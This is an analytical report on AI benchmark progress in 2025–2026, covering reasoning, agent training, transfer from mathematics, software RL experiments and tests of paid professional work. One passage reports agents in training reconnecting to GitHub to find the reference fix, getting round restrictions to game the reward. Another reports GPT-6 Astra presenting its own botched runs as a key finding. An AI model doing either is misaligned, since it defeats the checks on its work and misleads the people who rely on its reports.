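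| Pair | Main change | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Long reasoning | 39.2% → 79.8% (6.1) | 42.0% → 49.2% (1.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 → Kimi K2 | Agent training | 46.7% → 49.5% (1.1) | 38.8% → 65.8% (3.0) |
| Kimi K2 0905 → K2 Thinking | Long reasoning | 51.0% → 94.5% (17) | 69.2% → 71.3% (1.1) |

The AIME scores are from 2024 for the first pair and 2025 for the others. K2 0905 is a September 2025 update of K2.

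From V3-0324 to K2, software scores rose a lot and mathematics scores hardly changed, which is almost the reverse of what happened from V3 to R1. On tau2-bench's phone-company customer service tasks, K2 scored 65.8% and V3-0324 scored 32.5%.

K2 differs from V3 in more than its agent training, because Moonshot pretrained it separately, on different data, and gave it about 50% more parameters in total. But a generally better network should have done better on other tests too, and the two models score within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge. K2's lead on software was also smaller in Agentless, the harness with a fixed series of steps, where V3 scored 36.6% and K2 scored 51.8%, an odds ratio of 1.9. Much of K2's advantage apparently comes from choosing its own actions well, which it practiced in agent training.

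Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, also from July 2025, gives a similar result. Its model card says it supports only a non-thinking mode. VentureBeat's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct launches and it might be the best coding model yet* reported a score of 67.0% on SWE-bench Verified, or 69.6% with up to 500 turns. In a launch post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Alibaba's developers said that the key challenge in training agents was the number of environments, and that they had built a system that ran 20,000 in parallel.

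A much smaller successor, Qwen3-Coder-Next, does slightly better. It uses 3 billion parameters for each token and scored between 70.6% and 71.3% in three harnesses, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses 37 billion, scored between 67.2% and 72.6% in the same tests. The Qwen Team describes the released version as instruction-tuned and does not mention a separate reasoning mode.

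The Qwen agent was trained by reinforcement learning on software tasks, in an environment that returned results. Its average run grew from 50 turns to 130, even though the training penalized runs that failed to finish within a maximum number of turns. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems that the model had to solve alone, the chain of thought grew longer instead.

"Non-thinking" is also an imprecise label in mathematics, because models with that label can still write out their working. Moonshot limited K2's answers to 8,192 tokens, which is enough for several pages of working, and K2 solved 69.6% of the 2024 AIME within that limit. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 83.1% on the 2025 AIME. These scores therefore do not show that models can solve hard mathematics without writing out steps.

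### Adding long reasoning to a trained agent

Moonshot built K2 Thinking on the same base model as K2 and trained it to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. If software had gained little from reasoning only because developers had not trained reasoning models as agents, K2 Thinking should have been a large improvement over K2. The scores for K2 Thinking come from Kimi's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. Those for K2 0905 come from copies of Moonshot's results table in NVIDIA's *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025) and on the website of FriendliAI, a company that hosts models.

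| Test | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 38.8% | 89.4% | 13 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 56.1% | 83.1% | 3.8 |
| Multi-SWE-bench (bugs in several languages) | 33.5% | 41.9% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.2% | 71.3% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 44.5% | 47.1% | 1.1 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 7.4% | 60.2% | 19 |

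The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only two points. Correcting for the benchmark's flawed tasks would raise the odds ratio only to 1.2. This is good evidence that fixing ordinary bugs needs less written reasoning than contest mathematics, and that the early gap was not entirely due to training.

BrowseComp also tests agent work, and scores on it rose as much as scores in mathematics. Part of that gain probably came from persistence. Moonshot reports that K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, while earlier models deteriorated after 30 to 50. A model that deteriorates after 40 searches will miss many obscure facts however well it reasons. Longer reasoning probably helped too, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored almost 20 points higher on the same test when only its reasoning setting changed.

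Tools can also replace some of the reasoning in mathematics. Without a thinking mode, K2 0905 scored 51.0% on the 2025 AIME, and access to Python raised its score to 75.2%, an odds ratio of 2.9. A short program can search through cases that would take thousands of tokens to write out. K2 Thinking scored 94.5% without Python, so running code replaced only part of the benefit of long reasoning.

### Does learning mathematics help with other work?

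Training on mathematics might teach a general skill that carries over to software, or it might teach mostly mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning. For each group of tests g, they averaged the relative gain over the base model:

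$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here B_g is the set of tests in the group and R_b is the score on test b. Their transferability index divides the gain on another group by the gain on mathematics:

$$TI_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means the other group improved along with mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy written solutions. Many of the models trained by supervised fine-tuning became worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

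The 20 models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using supervised fine-tuning and, separately, reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copied correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, either with or without its long reasoning. In reinforcement learning, its only feedback was a reward for a correct answer.

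| Training on mathematics | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | ACPBench (planning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 29.7% | 10.7% | 69.2% |
| Copying long reasoning | 52.0% | 21.9% | 68.6% | 42.3% |
| Copying ordinary answers | 16.0% | 23.5% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 40.6% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

Training a model to copy long reasoning improved its mathematics about as much as reinforcement learning did, but made it worse at programming contests and at following instructions. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the model's own attempts, while copying trains it to reproduce another model's text. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the model's internal activations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. On mathematics, reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used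 logical words such as "but" and "so".

The index exaggerates the transfer. It was 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but most of that comes from the planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7%. All three trained versions scored between 65% and 70% on that test, including the one that barely improved at mathematics, so the base model may simply not have answered in the required form. Without the planning test, the published scores give an index of about 15.

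Odds ratios lead to a similar conclusion. Reinforcement learning on mathematics multiplied the model's odds of success by 8.4 on the AIME and by 1.6 on contest programming. Some of the gain carried over to programming, but most of it was in mathematics. Huan and colleagues used questions rather than tasks with tools and an environment, so the transfer to agent work could be even smaller.

Training on code can also help with mathematics. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 83.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3-Next, a general model from the same base (an odds ratio of 2.1). However, the coding model's extra training also included some mathematical text, which may explain part of the difference.

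### Training on software directly

We can test the explanations about checking and environments directly by training a model on software tasks and measuring its performance before and after. The table shows SWE-bench Verified scores from three open experiments.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | Llama 3.3 70B | Reinforcement learning on recorded fixes | 5.4% | 34.8% |
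| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B with reasoning on | Reinforcement learning as an agent | about 22% | 42.2% |
| Nebius | Qwen3-30B, instruct version | Copying another agent's runs | 25.2% | 49.7% |

Meta's SWE-RL shows why software was harder to train on. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RL* that real software is expensive to run and often has no environment ready for it. They therefore rewarded the model for resembling the fix that human developers had accepted:

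$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the edit has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity to the human fix, from 0 to 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is computed without running the code, so it penalizes a correct fix that looks different from the reference fix. A bug may have many correct fixes, unlike an AIME problem, which has one right answer. A stricter version that rewarded only exact matches worked worse, and its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

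Most of the gain from 5.4% to 34.8% came from producing edits in the correct format. The original Llama model did so only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the trained model. Among correctly formatted edits, the original fixed about 44% of the bugs and the trained model about 36%. This does not mean that training made the model worse at repairs, because the original may have managed the format mostly on easy bugs. A version that learned by copying worked solutions followed the format equally well and scored 29.6%, so the odds ratio for reinforcement learning over copying was only 1.3.

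In that comparison, the experimenters also gave every model the files that needed changing. The trained model still failed on almost two thirds of the bugs, so finding the right files was not its only difficulty. Wei and colleagues raised the score to 41.0% by generating 500 candidate fixes for each bug and using tests to choose among them.

The Agentica team and Together AI trained DeepSWE as an agent. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview* attributes a gain of about 20%, apparently in percentage points, to just 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives the final score as 42.2% in a single attempt, which implies a starting score of about 22% and an odds ratio of about 2.6. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, could already reason at length, so the gain came from learning to apply its abilities to software. R1 gained much less on the same benchmark, but DeepSeek had trained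 it little on software.

The Nebius result shows that an agent can improve as much without reinforcement learning of its own or a long chain of thought. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* describes 67,074 recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder on problems from 1,823 software projects. Training a small model with no long-reasoning mode to copy runs from this collection roughly doubled its score. Qwen3-Coder had itself been trained partly by reinforcement learning, so the small model may have gained some of the benefits indirectly.

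These results favor the explanations based on training, but they do not separate a shortage of good tests from a shortage of environments, because the environment usually makes the test possible. In SWE-RL, Meta had about 11 million filtered code changes to draw on but gained only modestly over copying, which suggests that having plenty of problems is not enough if the reward is crude. The supply of problems with tests has since grown greatly. SWE-Gym, which Wei and colleagues call the first open training environment for software agents, had 2,438 tasks, while the Qwen Team generated about 800,000 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, largely by inserting bugs into working projects.

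Even with good tests, training can reward an agent for finding the real fix instead of fixing the bug itself. The Qwen Team removed the later versions of each project so that agents could not look up the fix, but as the agents improved, they learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download another copy. The team could not cut off the internet, because agents need it to install software, so it blocked commands that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool.

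The Qwen Team's experiments also support the idea that other obstacles explain the difference. Training on a wider variety of tool-call formats raised the score on SWE-bench Verified without adding data, and training in one harness carried over only weakly to others. Neither effect has much to do with how long a model reasons. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which allows no outside tools, fits this pattern.

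### A forecast from 2025

If training explains most of the progress in software, AI should improve faster on tasks that developers can score automatically than on other work. In April 2025, a participant in an online discussion of METR's o3 evaluation predicted that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks suited to reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic ones. The participant, who worked with METR's code, had noticed a growing gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and how useful they were in that codebase.

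The forecast for well-defined tasks has been accurate so far. The longest horizon grew from o3's hour and a half to about a working week by November 2026, doubling roughly every four months. METR's November results showed no slowdown, though some observers had expected one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer increase it so quickly.

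The seven-month forecast is harder to judge because no equally good series exists for realistic work. Over the 19 months from o3's release to METR's November update, doubling every three and a half months gives about 43-fold growth, while doubling every seven months gives less than sevenfold growth. Even METR's newer, more open-ended tasks need a clear way to score them, so they cannot settle whether the forecast is right. But the models are still weak at work that requires judgment, which fits the forecast.

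## Do the gains carry over to paid work?

AI agents can now finish some professional jobs without help, but in 2026 they failed most of the jobs that experts graded by the standards of paid work. Scores on these jobs are rising quickly, so at least part of the progress on benchmarks carries over to paid work. It is much harder to tell whether longer reasoning contributes to this progress, because tests of professional work usually compare different models rather than one model at several levels of reasoning effort.

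### What a test suite leaves out

On SWE-bench Verified, a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In paid work, the standard may be unwritten. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the result as a cluttered graph with too much information to communicate effectively. A staff designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same task. It is hard to write a rule for how much information is too much, so people learn to judge it from examples and colleagues' reactions.

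Employees also have to deal with other people and with plans that change during the day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days and had to follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%. The best score is high, but work in a simulated office is more clearly defined than in a real one because the designers had to decide in advance what counts as a completed day.

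Even an agent that did every computer task well would cover only part of most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has argued for regularly testing AI on tasks that people do at work. It began in February 2026 with the job of one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho. AI agents failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

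In October, Hong and colleagues reported on a larger trial with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues still count every task as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

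An agent can meet most of the items on a rubric and still finish almost no jobs, because it must meet every item to finish a job and the chances multiply, as they do over the steps of a long task. If an agent met each of ten items 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish about 1% of jobs. To finish half of them, it would have to meet each item 93% of the time. Real items are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands the request fails several at once, so the true chance is probably higher than 1%. Even so, a model could improve for a long time without finishing any jobs and then start to finish many within a few months.

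The average also leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average for the remaining tasks could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

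### Freelance projects and expert tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis and web applications. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. That is an odds ratio of 7.5 in about nine months, which is larger than DeepSeek-R1's gain over V3 on the AIME. However, the new models differ from the old ones in far more than reasoning.

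Much of that rise came from the newest model, Fable 5, which completed 16.1% of the projects in July. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. According to The Decoder, each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

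GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on November 1, 2026, is about as hard. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues worked with 14 specialized suppliers to write 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law, finance and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at release, 12%. Before the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

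Factors other than ability also affect these scores. Safety filters sometimes stop the Astra and Fable models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers their totals. By default, the legal and financial tasks give no partial credit, so nearly finished work scores zero. Kan and colleagues also chose fields that are hard for the best models, so a score of 19% does not mean that AI can do only a fifth of professional work. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, so leading on professional tasks overall does not guarantee leading in software.

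### Code that a maintainer would accept

Automatic tests are most common in software, but passing them is only part of a programmer's job. Human maintainers have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

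*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) describes a Scale AI test suite with 284 tasks of three kinds: answering an engineer's questions about a large codebase, writing missing tests, and refactoring code (reorganizing it without changing what it does). In May 2026, no agent scored above 50% on any of the three kinds.

- When answering questions, Claude models tended to reason from the source code without running it, even when the request asked for evidence from a running program. GPT models ran experiments but left parts of the question unanswered.
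- When writing tests, agents often produced ones that looked thorough but passed equally well on broken code. The leading model, when all of them used the same harness, wrote the fewest tests on average.
- When refactoring, agents usually kept the existing tests passing but missed some of the places that needed the same change, or left behind code that nothing used any more.

The best models scored in the high 50s on SWE-Bench Pro, where they only have to resolve an issue. The gap between this benchmark and SWE Atlas may be wider than the difference in scores. If the models failed all of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI later judged to be broken, they solved about 80% of the sound ones. But SWE Atlas may also have flawed tasks.

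Siegel also considers the agents unreliable, because they were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts as to succeed in all three. But if success were mostly luck, with an independent 45% chance on every attempt, an agent would succeed at least once in 83% of cases and all three times in 9%, a ratio of about nine. The lower ratio means that agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so trying again helps less than it would if failures were random.

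Scores have risen quickly here too. Over about eight months, successive Claude Opus models roughly tripled their score on answering questions about a codebase and more than doubled their scores on refactoring and writing software tests.

### Research and judgment

Results conflict most on research work. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that a program can score, but the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks without an automatic check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did.

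The models have improved at designing evaluations, however. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would want to run. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a more favorable result for AI in *TasteVal*. They gave Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, needing less than half as much for the same progress. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

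The two results may differ because the tasks gave the models different kinds of feedback. In TasteVal, the model sees whether its idea worked in one experiment before it chooses the next. It can't run an experiment to find out what METR's researchers would find useful, which depends on what they already know and worry about. If this explanation is right, models are already better than experts at some research decisions, as long as they get measurable results along the way.

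People can also supply the judgment themselves and use AI for the rest. In a pilot study that METR reported in November 2026, people working with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The study shows an improvement from one model to another carrying over to work that people direct, but it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Another METR study from that month, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence is.

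OpenAI has published more about work inside the company. In September, it announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026). The system carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up on where its agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Both are technical work, so the distinction between code and judgment does not fully explain the gap.

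Naam compared METR's trend with the internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% chance of success, Naam calculates that a model's horizon on METR's scale is 33 times as long as OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google found. For the best models on September 1, Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's trend. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

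An 80% horizon of 12 minutes seems inconsistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Both figures could be right if some tasks fail regardless of length, for example because a request is impossible or leaves out something the agent needs to know. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, but only 59% to succeed on 50% overall. Such failures would therefore shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Naam's critics also raised the possibility that some tasks are impossible. The comparison is also indirect, because Naam estimated METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's general index.

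### Does longer reasoning help with professional work?

The headline results for the Remote Labor Index, GDPx, FrontierCode 2.0, SWE Atlas, ORGWorld and Epoch AI's work tasks rank models against one another. They don't compare the same model at low and high reasoning effort, or with reasoning on and off, so they don't show whether the gains from trained reasoning carry over to paid work. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, but the scores don't show whether the difference came from better pretraining, more practice as an agent or longer reasoning.

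Newer models do not always need more time to do better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop test, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of working speed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The improvement could still have come partly from reasoning that Astra did not write out, since it can do far more than earlier models in a single pass through its network.

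*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with and without written reasoning on a medical task. Stereotactic radiosurgery treats a small brain tumor with one large dose of radiation. The planner has to cover the tumor while protecting sensitive parts nearby, such as the brainstem and the optic nerves. In the study, two versions of an agent planned the treatment of 41 past patients. One version used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the other used Llama 3.1-70B, a non-reasoning model.

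In each round, the agent adjusted the settings of the hospital's planning software, the software calculated the dose, and the agent read the result. The agent stopped when the plan met every clinical goal or after ten rounds. A medical physicist then reviewed the plans. If a plan's high-dose region did not match the tumor's shape closely enough, the agent got a standard request to improve the match.

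| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of the target covered | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Format errors, all patients | 122 | 25 |
| Median format errors per patient | 3 | 0 |
| Passages that check a limit before acting | 0 | 457 |
| Passages that correct an earlier step | 0 | 735 |
| Passages that weigh a trade-off | 7 | 609 |

Both versions covered at least 95% of the target in every patient, as the clinical standard requires. The plans that doctors had used covered a median of 96.5%. The dose calculation gave both agents exact feedback after every change, as a test suite does for a programmer, which may be why even the version without reasoning reached the required coverage. Reasoning made a clearer difference after the physicist's request, when both versions improved the match between the dose and the tumor but the reasoning version came closer to the human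 plans.

The reasoning agent made a fifth as many format errors, meaning output that the software could not read. These errors matter in a hospital because each one interrupts the planning, but developers can often prevent them by forcing the output into the right format or asking the model to try again. The large differences in the last three rows are weaker evidence because they come from a script that counted phrases such as "would exceed" and "at the cost of". A model that writes long reasoning will use more of these phrases whether or not they improve the plan.

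The study cannot show how much of any difference came from reasoning, because the two versions used different models from different companies. The reasoning model was less than half the size of the other, so size does not explain its advantage, but better training in structured output could.

In software, Mehta's web application experiment comes closest to testing a professional task at two effort levels. The higher setting did much better on the first try, but this advantage disappeared when the request also included a polished visual design, which is harder to check.

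SWE Atlas suggests that the strongest agents differ from weaker ones mainly in how much they investigate. The best models ran code more often to answer questions, and searched and read more before writing tests. Agents also explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their developers' own harnesses as in a general one, and scored noticeably higher there. These are correlations, and an agent may need good reasoning to know what to investigate. The results still fit the earlier finding that Kimi-K3 used its extra reasoning on agent tasks mostly to look things up and check its work.

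More careful checking would probably catch some failures on professional tasks. In Hong and colleagues' trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Rechecking the settings could have revealed the mistake. Checking could also catch incomplete files, which seem to be common when AI does freelance work. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 35.7% of the failures in early Remote Labor Index results were due to incomplete or malformed work, and 45.6% to work below a professional standard.

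Longer reasoning is less likely to help when the agent lacks information or has poor taste. A model designing an evaluation for METR could think for hours without learning which questions the staff most want to answer, although it could find out by asking them. Fable 5.1 made its cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, and more reasoning effort hardly improved the models' choices in *The Tasteful Agent*.

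Companies' spending is some indirect evidence that more computation is useful in paid work. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI evidently considers heavy use worthwhile, at least for its own research. But its researchers often run several agents at once, so the spending covers parallel work and long runs of actions as well as reasoning.
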